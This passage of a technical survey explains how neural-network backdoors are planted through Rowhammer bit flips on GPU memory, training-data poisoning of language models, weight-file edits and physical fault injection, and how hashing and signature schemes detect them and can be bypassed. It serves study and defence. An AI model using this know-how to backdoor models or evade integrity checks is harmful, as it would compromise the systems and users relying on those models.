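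The researchers used four of the flips against five ImageNet classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two changed the highest exponent bit, which multiplies an ordinary weight by 65,536 in this format, and accuracy fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The other two changed a mantissa bit and had almost no effect. The attacker did not need to hit a particular weight. Each test shifted the model in memory up to 50 times, by a random distance each time, and recorded the worst result. About eight attempts were usually enough. Someone inserting a backdoor would have to hit a specific weight or one of a limited set, which is much harder with so few weak cells.

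Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a way around this scarcity in *GPUBreach*. A page table records where each page of a program's data is in physical memory, and an Nvidia card keeps these tables in the same memory as its users' data. The researchers flipped a bit in a table belonging to the attacker's own program, and could then read and write all of the card's memory, including other users' data. They also took control of the host computer.

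With this method, a backdoor attacker would no longer depend on naturally weak cells. After one suitable flip in a page table, the attacker can write any value to any weight without causing collateral flips. TBT's 413 changes would be no harder to make than OneFlip's single change. Zhao and colleagues' assumption that an attacker can set weights freely would also hold, although it looked unrealistic for Rowhammer. White-box access would be easier to get too, because the same method can read a model's weights, as Lin and colleagues demonstrated on a running language model.

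They used this power to attack classifiers, but not to insert a backdoor. They altered one instruction in a widely used mathematics library on the card, which reduced the accuracy of five networks to about 0.1%. They preferred this to changing weights because users can't easily inspect the code on the card.

*GPUBreach* still had only about 45 flips per gigabyte to work with. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, reached between 72,000 and 377,000 per gigabyte on four workstation cards with error correction off. The strongest attack on ordinary DDR4 memory that it cites reached about 550,000. For a selective backdoor, the last column uses the formula for matching pages to estimate the chance of finding a weak cell for one chosen bit within one gigabyte, if half of the cells flip in the right direction.

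| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte | Chance of a match in one gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.02% |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.07% |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 67% |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 68% |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 83% |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 99.7% |

The estimate assumes that the attacker can position weights in steps of four kilobytes. Nvidia's driver usually allocates memory in blocks of two megabytes, which would make a match about 512 times rarer. However, some memory managers for AI programs split these blocks into smaller pieces. Even so, the lack of weak cells is no longer an obvious barrier on these cards.

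None of the three studies inserts a selective backdoor. *GPUHammer* and the model attack in *GPUBreach* destroy a model's accuracy, while *GPUThor* crashes the card or takes over the host. Similar attacks could plausibly insert a backdoor on a graphics card, but none of the studies tests this.

### What error correction still prevents

Error correction can fail silently when three bits in a block are wrong. The hardware compares the data with the check bits, and three flips can produce the same mismatch as a single flip somewhere else. The hardware then flips a bit that was right, leaving the block with four wrong bits and giving no warning. According to *GPUThor*, researchers had already defeated error correction in ordinary DDR3, DDR4 and DDR5 memory. But it had stopped every earlier attack on graphics cards, because two flips almost never fell in the same block.

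With far more flips, two or more sometimes fall in the same protected block of memory. Lin and colleagues infer that Nvidia's error-correcting code protects blocks of 16 bytes. In tests with error correction off, they found 387 blocks with two flips and two blocks with three. They then turned error correction on for the RTX A6000 and hammered four banks. The card detected 94 errors that it couldn't correct, roughly one an hour, and failed to detect one corruption.

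After an uncorrectable error, the card takes about ten milliseconds to stop all programs, and it then needs a reset. If the error is in a page table, an attacker can use that time to take over a host computer that doesn't restrict the card's access to its memory. The silent corruption gave the attacker control without a time limit, even on a host with that restriction. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the attack itself took less than two minutes.

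These results undermine error correction as a defense against page-table attacks much more than as a defense against direct changes to weights. Two flips in a block of weights would shut the card down, and the operator would have to reload the model. An attacker would need three flips in one block, in positions that produce a useful backdoor together with the fourth bit that the hardware wrongly changes. With only one silent corruption in four banks, an attacker is very unlikely to find such a combination. But once an attacker controls a page table, error correction offers no protection, because it treats the attacker's changes as legitimate writes.

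Press reports have slightly overstated the result. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) describes a takeover with error correction enabled on all four cards. The researchers could test this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them enable error correction.

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports that Nvidia recommended turning on error correction in 2025. After *GPUThor*, Nvidia expanded its advice in August 2026 to include using an IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a card can reach. It also advised operators to monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review how users share cards. OSG (2026), which relayed the guidance to research computing centres, warned that error correction "should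 not be treated as a complete mitigation by itself". A driver update doesn't fully solve the problem either, since the weakness is in the memory chips.

### Data-centre memory

The limited evidence on HBM so far favours defenders. *GPUHammer* found no flips on an A100 with HBM2e, and *GPUThor* found none on an A30 with HBM2. Its attack also failed on the newer workstation cards and the GDDR6X card that Lin and colleagues tried. According to The Next Web, Nvidia says it saw no flips on HBM2e with the same methods.

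No study cited here reports a Rowhammer flip on HBM in a working graphics processor, but this doesn't show that HBM is immune. Lin and colleagues cite bench tests, with equipment that controls the memory directly, in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip after a row was opened about 20,000 times, compared with about 10,000 for DDR4. The absence of flips in complete graphics processors could be due to stronger cells, a different built-in defence, or error correction inside the memory chips that hides single flips. According to *GPUBreach*, Nvidia has warned in a notice that several generations of its processors may be affected, including Hopper, which uses HBM in data centres. None of the studies cited here tests the newest data-centre chips.

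### Other ways to change a weight

Even without full control of the memory, an attacker can also insert a backdoor through the page table, which records where each block of weights is stored. *Deep-TROJ* (2024), which Roy and colleagues list among earlier inference-time backdoors, replaces weights instead of editing them. It uses a bit flip to change the page table's record, so the model reads a different block in place of the original. The attacker must then find a replacement block that produces the backdoor and leaves other answers intact.

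An attacker could cause faults with a laser, which requires opening the chip, or by lowering the processor's supply voltage. Voltage faults tend to disturb calculations in progress, so they are less suited to making a lasting change to one stored weight.

### How practical the attack is

For now, the practical risk of a selective backdoor through Rowhammer appears low. The attacker must share memory with the victim, know the exact weights, have mapped that particular chip and be able to influence where the weights are stored. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker also needs access to the model's inputs afterwards. Tol and colleagues and Roy and colleagues show that all these steps can work together, but on desktop computers they controlled and with small image classifiers. The attacker's map becomes useless if a cloud provider moves the model to another machine, so Roy and colleagues consider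 long-lived services on fixed hardware the most suitable targets.

An attacker who met these conditions might also have more attractive options. Full access to a graphics card's memory exposes cryptographic keys and private data, and control of the host lets the attacker replace the model file or alter the model's answers directly. Changing a few weights makes sense mainly for an attacker who wants the model to keep working for a long time and fail only on particular inputs. None of the papers and security notices cited here describes a case outside a laboratory, although a backdoor that disappears when the machine restarts would leave little evidence.

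The risk is higher on shared workstation cards. *GPUHammer* reported 16 flips per gigabyte, and only about a year later *GPUThor* reported tens or hundreds of thousands. Error correction uses about 6% of a card's memory and slows it by up to 10%. *GPUBreach* reported that two cloud providers left it off by default, so an attacker wouldn't need to defeat it on those cards.

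## How this differs from poisoning the training data

An attacker can also insert a backdoor before the model is trained, by planting misleading examples in its training data. This method, called data poisoning, is older and better known. A poisoned model can behave just like one with flipped bits. The main difference is that poisoning puts the backdoor in the model's file, and therefore in every copy, while a memory fault puts it only in the copy that is running.

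### How poisoned examples create a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the classic demonstration of data poisoning. The attacker is a company that trains networks for customers. It copies some of the training images, adds a small mark to each copy, and labels the copies as the class it wants the mark to produce. It then trains the network in the usual way. Only the mark distinguishes a falsely labelled copy from its original, so training can lower the loss on both only by making the network detect the mark and prioritise it over the rest of the image. The objective resembles the one used for bit-flip attacks, with one loss for triggered inputs and another for ordinary ones, but it doesn't limit how many bits may change.

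In a network that reads handwritten digits, the mark was a single bright pixel in a corner of the image. Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. At worst, the network failed to give the false label to 0.09% of the marked images, and its error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set. In some of the poisoned networks, the first layer appeared to contain filters dedicated to recognising the mark.

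They also poisoned a traffic sign detector, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector mistook 90% of the marked stop signs for speed limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%. It made the same mistake with a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it. This was only one photograph, but it tested a physical trigger, whereas the bit-flip attacks on image classifiers described earlier added their triggers digitally.

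Language models learn from far more data, much of it from the public web, and researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. At a share of 0.1%, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take 260 million tokens of poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document began normally, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish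 after the phrase.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but at none with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. The increase exceeded 200 in all the models trained on at least 250 poisoned documents, and an increase of 50 means the text is visibly damaged. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the backdoor made a model switch from English to German, and when the examples were in fine-tuning data.

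The implications for finished products are less clear. Developers train a language model further before releasing it as an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives that training. Gibberish is also an easy behaviour to teach. In its summary of the study, Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complex behaviour.

### The two routes compared

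| | Poisoned training data | Bit flips in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | A way to get examples into the training data | A process on the machine that runs the model, and suitable weak memory cells |
| Moment of entry | During training, before the final tests | While the model is in use, after those tests |
| Knowledge of the final weights | None | Usually exact |
| Choice of trigger | Almost free | Usually has to suit features the model already has |
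| Weights changed | Nearly all, most of them slightly | Usually between one and a few hundred |
| After a restart | Backdoor remains | Backdoor disappears if the machine reads a clean file from disk |
| Other copies of the model | All contain the backdoor | Unaffected |
| Evidence | In the training data, if the developer keeps it, and in every copy of the weights | In one machine's memory, until somebody reloads the model |

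A poisoner doesn't need to know the final weights, because training produces the backdoor. This makes poisoning possible against private models, whose weights are hard to access. However, the poisoner has to get the examples into the training data, which is difficult. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by their access to data that a developer will actually use, rather than by how many documents they could write. A poisoner who posts text on the web also can't target one customer, since the text affects whoever trains on it, whereas an attacker who flips bits can alter the model on one machine without affecting its other users.

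The choice of trigger depends on how much of the network an attacker can change. Training can teach a network to recognize almost any mark, so the poisoner can pick one that is easy to apply or inconspicuous. With a few bit flips, an attacker usually has to find a feature the network already has and compute a pattern that activates it more strongly. Such a pattern may fool an unaltered network too, as ProFlip's often did. An arbitrary mark should affect an unaltered network much less, which is consistent with Gu and colleagues' results. In one test, they trained a sign detector to give marked signs a random wrong class. A yellow square lowered a clean detector's accuracy from 90% to 82%, but the poisoned detector classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly. The contrast is weaker for language models, where TrojBits could use a rare string as a trigger and Flip-Agent could use an ordinary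 word.

Poisoning changes weights throughout the network because each training step adjusts nearly all of them. An attacker therefore can't simply train a poisoned version and then reproduce it in memory, as Tol and colleagues found when they tried.

### Why only one of them leaves a lasting trace

Poisoned training data puts the backdoor in the weights before the developer saves them at the end of training. The backdoor therefore remains when the model is restarted, downloaded or converted for other software.

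A backdoor can survive training for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a poisoned American traffic-sign detector on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of unmarked signs but 61.6% of those bearing the backdoor's trigger mark. For a network built from a clean detector, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so most of the drop came from the backdoor. To strengthen the backdoor, they found the neurons in the American detector that responded to the mark and multiplied their incoming weights by 20 before retraining. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on marked Swedish signs and 68.3% on unmarked ones.

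A memory fault that flips a bit in the loaded weights leaves the file on disk unchanged, because a program that runs a model only reads the weights. Reloading them therefore removes the flip, unless it is in the operating system's copy of the file in memory. The training data contains no evidence of the attack because the attacker never touched that data.

Roy and colleagues conclude that inference-time attacks leave no forensic traces, but this is true of the model only after somebody reloads it. Until then, the altered weights in memory differ from those in the file, and anyone who compares the two can find the exact bits that changed.

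Evidence of poisoning lasts but is harder to recognise. The owner has no clean version to compare the model with, because training only ever produced the backdoored weights. The file matches the developer's original exactly, since the original also contains the backdoor. The poisoned examples may still be in the training data, but it is difficult to find 250 documents among billions of tokens without knowing the trigger, and a customer who only downloads the model usually can't see the data.

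### Editing the weight file

An attacker who can write to the model's file can insert a lasting backdoor without any poisoned data. Dumford and Scheirer (2018) did this to a face recognition network in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*. The attacker wants the system to accept their face as a particular user's, so their unaltered face is the trigger. The researchers randomly changed about 1% of the weights in one layer, tested the result, kept the best version and repeated the process.

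Dumford and Scheirer's attack was slow and often failed. A couple of hundred attempts took between 12 and 18 hours. Of 150 pairs of impostor and user, only 15% produced a network that accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time while staying within 1.5 percentage points of its original accuracy on other faces. The best few networks accepted the impostor about 75% of the time. The attack needs no access to the training data, as Dumford and Scheirer stress, but they tested each altered network on about 10,000 pictures, so the attacker still needs plenty of suitable data.

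Later, in *Subnet Replacement* (2021), Qi, Zhu and colleagues set a backdoor's weights directly. They overwrite a narrow part of the network with a small network of their own, which produces a large activation when it detects the trigger. The attacker has to know the architecture but not the weights, because the replacement doesn't depend on the values it overwrites. A further paper on the method, *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2021), emphasises that it also needs no gradients from the victim's model. The attacker builds the small network and can therefore choose the trigger, as in poisoning. The victim's network loses whatever the overwritten part did, but it can probably spare that part for the same reason that attackers find so many little-used weights. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also sets a backdoor's weights directly.

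*Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020) describes an attack that can change weights throughout the network but keeps each change very small, so that the changes could pass for the rounding differences that occur when a model moves to other hardware or software. This is nearly the opposite of a bit-flip attack, and Rowhammer is badly suited to it because it would have to change far too many bits.

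By November 2026, working out such edits no longer required an expert. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents edit the weights of models that interpret images and text, with success rates of 78% to 100%, for less than $30 per model. The agents changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of the weights, but even the smallest edit changed about 14,000 weights, far more than the attacks designed for Rowhammer.

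A backdoor added by editing a model's file persists, as one added by poisoning does. If the attacker edits the file in a public repository, the backdoor also spreads to everyone who downloads it. Unlike a poisoned model, an edited one once had a clean version, so the edit can be detected by comparing the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with one recorded before the edit. People don't always check. Gu and colleagues found a public model whose file did not match its published hash, probably because of a harmless update, and none of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch.

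### Temporary faults with lasting effects

A memory fault during training can also end up in the saved file. *DeepVenom*, by Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, flips bits while the victim is fine-tuning a model. The training program keeps updating the weights in memory and then saves them, so the effect of a temporary fault becomes permanent. The saved file contains a backdoor even though all the training data is clean.

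It may seem surprising that further training doesn't repair the damage. For a weight wₖⱼ in the last layer, the gradient that training uses on each example is

∂ℓ/∂wₖⱼ = (pₖ − yₖ) · aⱼ,

where pₖ is the probability the network gives to class k, yₖ is 1 if k is the right class and 0 otherwise, and aⱼ is the activation that reaches the weight. If clean examples hardly activate feature j, the gradient is close to zero and training leaves the weight almost unchanged. The property that hides an altered weight from ordinary tests also protects it from ordinary training.

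The same effect may help explain why poisoned backdoors fade slowly. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. The effect protects a backdoor only partly, because training changes other weights it relies on.

### A fault as the trigger

In the attacks described so far, a fault creates the backdoor and an input activates it. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) presents LATCH, an attack in which the backdoor is already in the model when the victim installs it, and a physical fault activates the backdoor. The earlier attack TBA also prepares a model for a later fault, but that fault alters a stored weight. The fault in LATCH alters an input value or an intermediate result during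 one calculation and leaves the weights unchanged.

The attacker plants the backdoor during training or by editing the finished weights. In the training version, Hommes and colleagues set one value inside the network to a fixed number for 10% of the training examples and labelled these examples with the target class. After the victim installs the model on a small device, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse or a brief disturbance of the power supply to produce the same value. The attacker must be close to the device and have studied an identical one.

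Hommes and colleagues report attack success rates of 100% on the hardware, but they count only the attempts in which the fault produced the intended value. With electromagnetic pulses, this happened in 6% to 34% of attempts, depending on the target. Where the rate was 13%, it took a median of six tries. Voltage faults were more reliable in most tests, at nearly 100%. Hommes and colleagues state that the same faults don't affect a model without the backdoor, so both parts of the attack are necessary.

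Because the trigger never appears in the input, many existing backdoor tests have no trigger to find. Hommes and colleagues tried four well-known detection methods on networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. With an ordinary pixel as the trigger, all four detected the backdoor in the digit network and three did so in the CIFAR-10 network. When the trigger was a value in the second layer, only one detected it in the digit network and none did in the CIFAR-10 network. However, the altered weights are in the file, so LATCH lacks the main advantage of a memory fault, which is that the stored model stays clean.

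### Which defences carry over

Filtering the training data does not stop bit flips or edited weight files, because the attacker adds no training examples. Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat "defense-favored", since the attacker has to choose the examples first and the developer can then examine both the data and the model. Someone who flips bits in a running model acts after the developer has finished those checks, so the timing favours the attacker.

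Methods that examine a trained model are more widely useful, because they don't depend on how the backdoor got there. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a programme on them for several years. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, but works best on small models and when similar models are available for comparison. The other, trigger inversion, searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor. It takes more computation but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for today's large language models.

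Both approaches can find a backdoor in an edited file or in a file left by DeepVenom. Dabholkar and colleagues gave an AI agent only the weights of their models, and it identified every edited model without flagging any clean ones. The test included only seven edited models, each with thousands of changed weights, so it is weak evidence that an agent could detect a single flipped bit.

Developers normally apply the same methods to the file before release. To detect a memory fault, the methods would have to examine the weights in memory after the attack, and even then one altered weight among millions might not stand out statistically. Another problem is that trigger inversion can also find patterns that fool a model nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans. Some bit-flip attacks have high trigger-only rates, which suggests that their triggers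 partly exploit the same kind of weakness.

Gu and colleagues recommended getting models from trusted sources and checking digital signatures, which show who released a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Signatures protect against later edits to the file, but they don't help if the developer unknowingly signed a poisoned model, and they can't detect a change in memory after the program has checked and loaded the file. Screening inputs for triggers is more useful against altered weights because it takes place while the model is in use, but it can't detect a trigger that occurs only inside the network, or an attack that uses unmodified inputs.

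Removing a backdoor is much easier after a memory fault than after data poisoning. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody has found a way to remove one completely from a trained model without harming its normal performance, and the owner can't be sure that nothing remains. If the change is only in memory, the owner can restore every bit by reloading the clean file from disk, without knowing the trigger or finding the altered weight.

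## Detecting the change by checking the stored weights

The most direct way to find a flipped bit is to compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy or summary of the original weights. Any difference is evidence of a change, so the defender does not need to know the trigger or the attacker's method. But reading a large model takes time, so many schemes check only part of it or check only for certain kinds of change.

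### Hashing the weights in memory

SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, computes a 256-bit fingerprint from any amount of data. Changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If the operator hashes the weights after loading them and gets the same result an hour later, every bit is almost certainly the same. The check works equally well for a flip in an exponent or in the lowest mantissa bit, however rarely the altered weight affects an answer.

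However, the operator has to hash the right copy. Hashing the file on disk misses a fault in memory, because the fault never reaches the disk. If the model runs on a graphics card, hashing the copy in the host's working memory misses a bit flip on the card. The reference hash must also be computed from the weights in the form in which the model runs, because converting or quantising them during loading changes their bytes. The operator can compute it from the loaded weights, but then a bit flip that happened during loading becomes part of the reference.

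Consider a model of 16 GB, which is 8 billion weights of 16 bits, on hardware that hashes 4 GB per second. One check takes 4 seconds. For a model of size S, a hashing speed R and a time T from the start of one check to the start of the next, the share of time spent on hashing is

c = S / (R × T),

and a flip at a random moment goes unnoticed for an average of about

g = T / 2.

| Time between checks | Share of time spent hashing | Average time before detection |
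|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute | 6.7% | 30 seconds |

Multiplying the two formulas gives c × g = S / 2R, which is 2 seconds here for any schedule. Halving the delay therefore doubles the hashing work, and only faster hashing or less data can reduce both.

If a service checks its weights every ten minutes, a bit flipped at a random time stays in place for five minutes on average before the next check. At ten requests per second, the service would send out about 3,000 answers from the altered model in that time, and a backdoor may need to work only once. An attacker who knows the schedule can flip the bit just after a check and have almost the full ten minutes.

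A single hash doesn't show where the change is. With a separate 32-byte hash for each 4-kilobyte page, the operator could find the damaged page and reload only that one. The hashes would take up about 125 MB, or 0.8% of the model's size.

### Early checks for image classifiers

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers looked for checks that needed little enough computation to run alongside every inference. They worked mainly with 8-bit image classifiers and mostly aimed to detect sabotage, so their schemes are now chiefly of historical interest. For backdoors, a useful test is whether the schemes would detect OneFlip, which flips a single lower exponent bit of a floating-point weight. The schemes predate OneFlip and their designers tested them against other attacks, so this section infers the answers from how the schemes work.

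Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, reduced each group of weights to a signature of two bits:

1. Divide a layer's weights into groups of G, choosing weights for each group that are far apart in the layer.
2. Reverse the signs of some weights, as determined by a secret 16-bit key.
3. Add up the group to get a sum M.
4. Store the two bits S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

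The program recomputes the signature whenever it fetches the weights from main memory. Suppose a group contains 5, −12, 20 and 3, and the key reverses no signs. The sum is 16 and both signature bits are 0. If an attacker flips the top bit of the first weight, 5 becomes −123, the sum becomes −112 and both bits become 1. Flipping a top bit always moves the sum by 128, which changes S_B. Two such flips in one group may move the sum by 256, which changes S_A, or cancel out and go undetected. The secret key and the scattered groups make it harder for an attacker to arrange a cancellation.

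RADAR detected about 96% of bit flips in an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet. With 512 weights per group, the signatures took up 5.6 KB, and the check added 1.8% to the running time on a simulated processor, compared with about 10% for a standard error-detecting code.

RADAR also tries to repair the network by setting every weight in a damaged group to zero, which does limited harm because most weights are small. After ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, the repair raised it to between 60.7% and 66.3%, depending on group size. The abstract gives a repaired accuracy above 69%, but the detailed results don't support this.

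The signature is much less sensitive to changes in lower bits. If the attacker flips the second-highest bit in the example, 5 becomes 69, the sum becomes 80 and both signature bits stay at 0. A flip that changes a weight by 2ᵇ changes S_B in only about 2ᵇ out of 128 cases, or half the time for the second-highest bit. This weakness mattered little for sabotage, where the usual search chose the top bit in over 90% of cases. But flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight from 0 to 1 makes the weight negative, so an attacker who wants to raise a weight by changing a 0 to a 1 has to use a lower bit. Li and colleagues suggest adding a third signature bit to cover the second-highest position.

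RADAR was not designed for floating-point weights. If an operator treated each 32-bit weight as four 8-bit integers, the lowest exponent bit would be the top bit of a byte, and RADAR would always detect a flip there. The next three exponent bits would have values of 1, 2 and 4 in their byte, so RADAR would detect flips in them roughly 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, respectively. The OneFlip example that raises a weight from 0.107 to 1.707 flips the second of these three bits, so RADAR would detect it roughly 2% of the time.

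RADAR is also less suited to language models. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, ran it on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. It added 2% to 5% to the time a model took to read a prompt, but up to 131% to the time it took to produce each new token. Producing a token requires little calculation for each weight read, so RADAR's extra calculations slow it down much more. They also showed that an attacker who knows RADAR's full configuration can add a second flip to keep the signature unchanged.

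### Sensitive layers and decoy neurons

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, used an 8-bit hash for each layer instead. The owner shuffles the numbers from 0 to 255 into a table T and feeds in the layer's bytes x₁, x₂ and so on in a secret order:

hᵢ = T[hᵢ₋₁ ⊕ xᵢ].

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or, which compares two bytes bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. If one byte changes, the number looked up in T changes, and T gives a different result because no two of its entries are equal. The later bytes are unchanged, so the difference carries through to the end. HASHTAG therefore always detects a change to a single byte in a layer it hashes. If several bytes change, there is a 1 in 256 chance that a later change cancels an earlier one.

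To save time, HASHTAG hashes only the layers where changes are likely to do the most damage. To find these layers, it estimates the sensitivity of each weight w as (w × ∂L/∂w)², where L is the loss, and averages the five highest values in each layer. In tests on six 8-bit classifiers, hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack, with no false alarms. This took at most 1.3 KB and less than 1% of the running time.

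The method can work on the bytes of a floating-point weight just as well as on 8-bit integers. It would therefore detect OneFlip's change with certainty if it hashed the last layer, and could not detect it otherwise. The sensitivity estimate is a poor guide to which layers to hash, because it is based on weights that affect ordinary accuracy, and OneFlip does not change those weights. In ResNet-20, the two highest-ranked layers were the first and seventh, while T-BFA's stealthy attacks put all their flips in the last layer. Hashing every layer would take little storage, at 257 bytes per layer, but the time needed would rise with the number of weights.

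*Concurrent Weight Encoding-based Detection for Bit-Flip Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020) describes an older scheme that monitors selected weights rather than whole layers. The scheme uses a secret key to turn the most sensitive weights into a binary code and raises an alarm if that code differs enough from the stored one. The following figures for ResNet-20 come from Javaheripi and Koushanfar's comparison.

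| Scheme | Detection rate | False alarms | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight encoding | 96% of attacks | 12% | 47 KB |
| RADAR | 97.5% of flips | 0% | 8.2 KB |
| HASHTAG, two layers | 100% of attacks | 0% | 0.5 KB |

Weight encoding would probably miss OneFlip's change. The altered weight may not be among those it monitors, and flipping one bit may change the code too little to be detected.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroPots*, questioned whether checking a fixed list of sensitive layers can be enough. They attacked a ResNet-20 three times, using different images to search for the bits, and no layer received a flip in all three attacks. They therefore added decoys to make the attacker's search more predictable. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation that reaches it, so the owner enlarges the activation of a few chosen neurons to raise the gradients of the weights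 leading out of them. An attacker who ranks bits by gradient is then likely to pick those weights, so the owner needs to check only them.

The decoy weights made up about 0.5% of a ResNet-34. Checking and repairing them required 99 KB of storage and took 0.69 milliseconds, compared with 14 milliseconds for a normal inference. Because the owner keeps a clean copy of these weights, the repair restores their exact values rather than setting them to zero. But *Crossfire* (2025), a later defence, points out that NeuroPots misses changes to other neurons and so can't certify that the whole model has been restored to its original state. An attacker who knows where the decoys are can avoid them, which Liu and colleagues count as a complete bypass.

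OneFlip would probably avoid the decoys even if the attacker didn't know about them, because the decoys attract searches for the most harmful flips and OneFlip rejects harmful flips.

### Comparing a test run with a stored one

*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) checks a language model's weights indirectly, through what they compute. The operator feeds a fixed test text into the clean model, has it generate one token, and stores the numbers that the last layer produces before the model picks the token. To check the model later, the operator repeats the run and compares the numbers. Any difference, however small, raises an alarm, so the test is much stricter than checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

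In the earlier worked example, the flip left the answer to an ordinary input unchanged, but an exact comparison of the scores would have exposed the flip. Such a comparison requires the machine to repeat the calculation in exactly the same way, because adding the numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

Tahmasivand and colleagues simulated 500,000 random single-bit flips in each of ten models. Longer test texts detected more flips, because they activate more of the network, but took more time. The table gives the range across the ten models. The overhead is for a check after every prompt and answers of up to 200 tokens.

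| Length of the test text | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8% to 48% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 66% to 97% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

The abstract's detection rate of more than 94% fits the average at 200 tokens, but five of the ten models were below it. The missed flips were mostly in the least significant bits, where rounding can erase the change. Tahmasivand and colleagues measured the effect of these flips on perplexity and found no meaningful change. Detection was close to 100% when several bits flipped, and LM-Fix detected every run of two published attacks that flip 5 to 25 chosen bits.

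The LM-Fix tests didn't include triggered backdoors. Flipping a lower exponent bit at least doubles or halves a weight, so LM-Fix should usually notice the change if the test text activates the feature behind the weight even slightly. Activations are rarely exactly zero in modern language models, which helps. TrojBits shows how an attacker could get around the test. It alters a table row that the model uses only when the text contains a rare trigger string. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) makes the similar criticism that a single fixed text may leave some neurons inactive, which an attacker could exploit. Changing the text regularly would make this harder, but each text needs its own stored result from a clean model.

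Once LM-Fix detects a change, it clears the processor's cache in case the fault is there. It then compares each layer's output with a stored value to find the damaged layer. Within that layer, it uses the positions where the output differs to find the columns that contain damaged weights, and a second test with the weight matrix rotated 90 degrees to find the rows. The damaged weights are where these rows and columns cross.

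The repair treats the damaged weights as unknowns in a set of equations. If a clean layer computed y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … for a known test input, and only w₁ is damaged, then

w₁ = (y − w₂x₂ − …) / x₁.

Recovering several unknown weights requires several test inputs. LM-Fix treats the stored bits of each weight as an integer so that rounding errors don't affect the result. It can restore up to 50 weights per layer, uses 1.9% to 5% extra memory, and is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

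### Finding the damaged part of a language model

BitFlipScope, from December 2025, concentrates on finding where a fault is. A language model consists of a stack of blocks, each of which adds its result to the numbers it receives. If the operator has a clean reference copy, BitFlipScope runs both models on the same inputs and compares these numbers block by block:

dₗ = 1 − cos(hₗ, h′ₗ).

Here hₗ and h′ₗ are the lists of numbers at block l in the clean and damaged models. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so dₗ is close to zero until the first damaged block. BitFlipScope then narrows the search to one part of that block, hashes its tables of weights and compares individual weights only where a hash differs. In a model with 16 blocks, this took about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion.

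Without a reference copy, BitFlipScope makes each block's contribution slightly stronger or weaker and measures how much the model's loss changes. If Fₗ is the calculation in block l, the block's output becomes

hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + α × Fₗ(hₗ),

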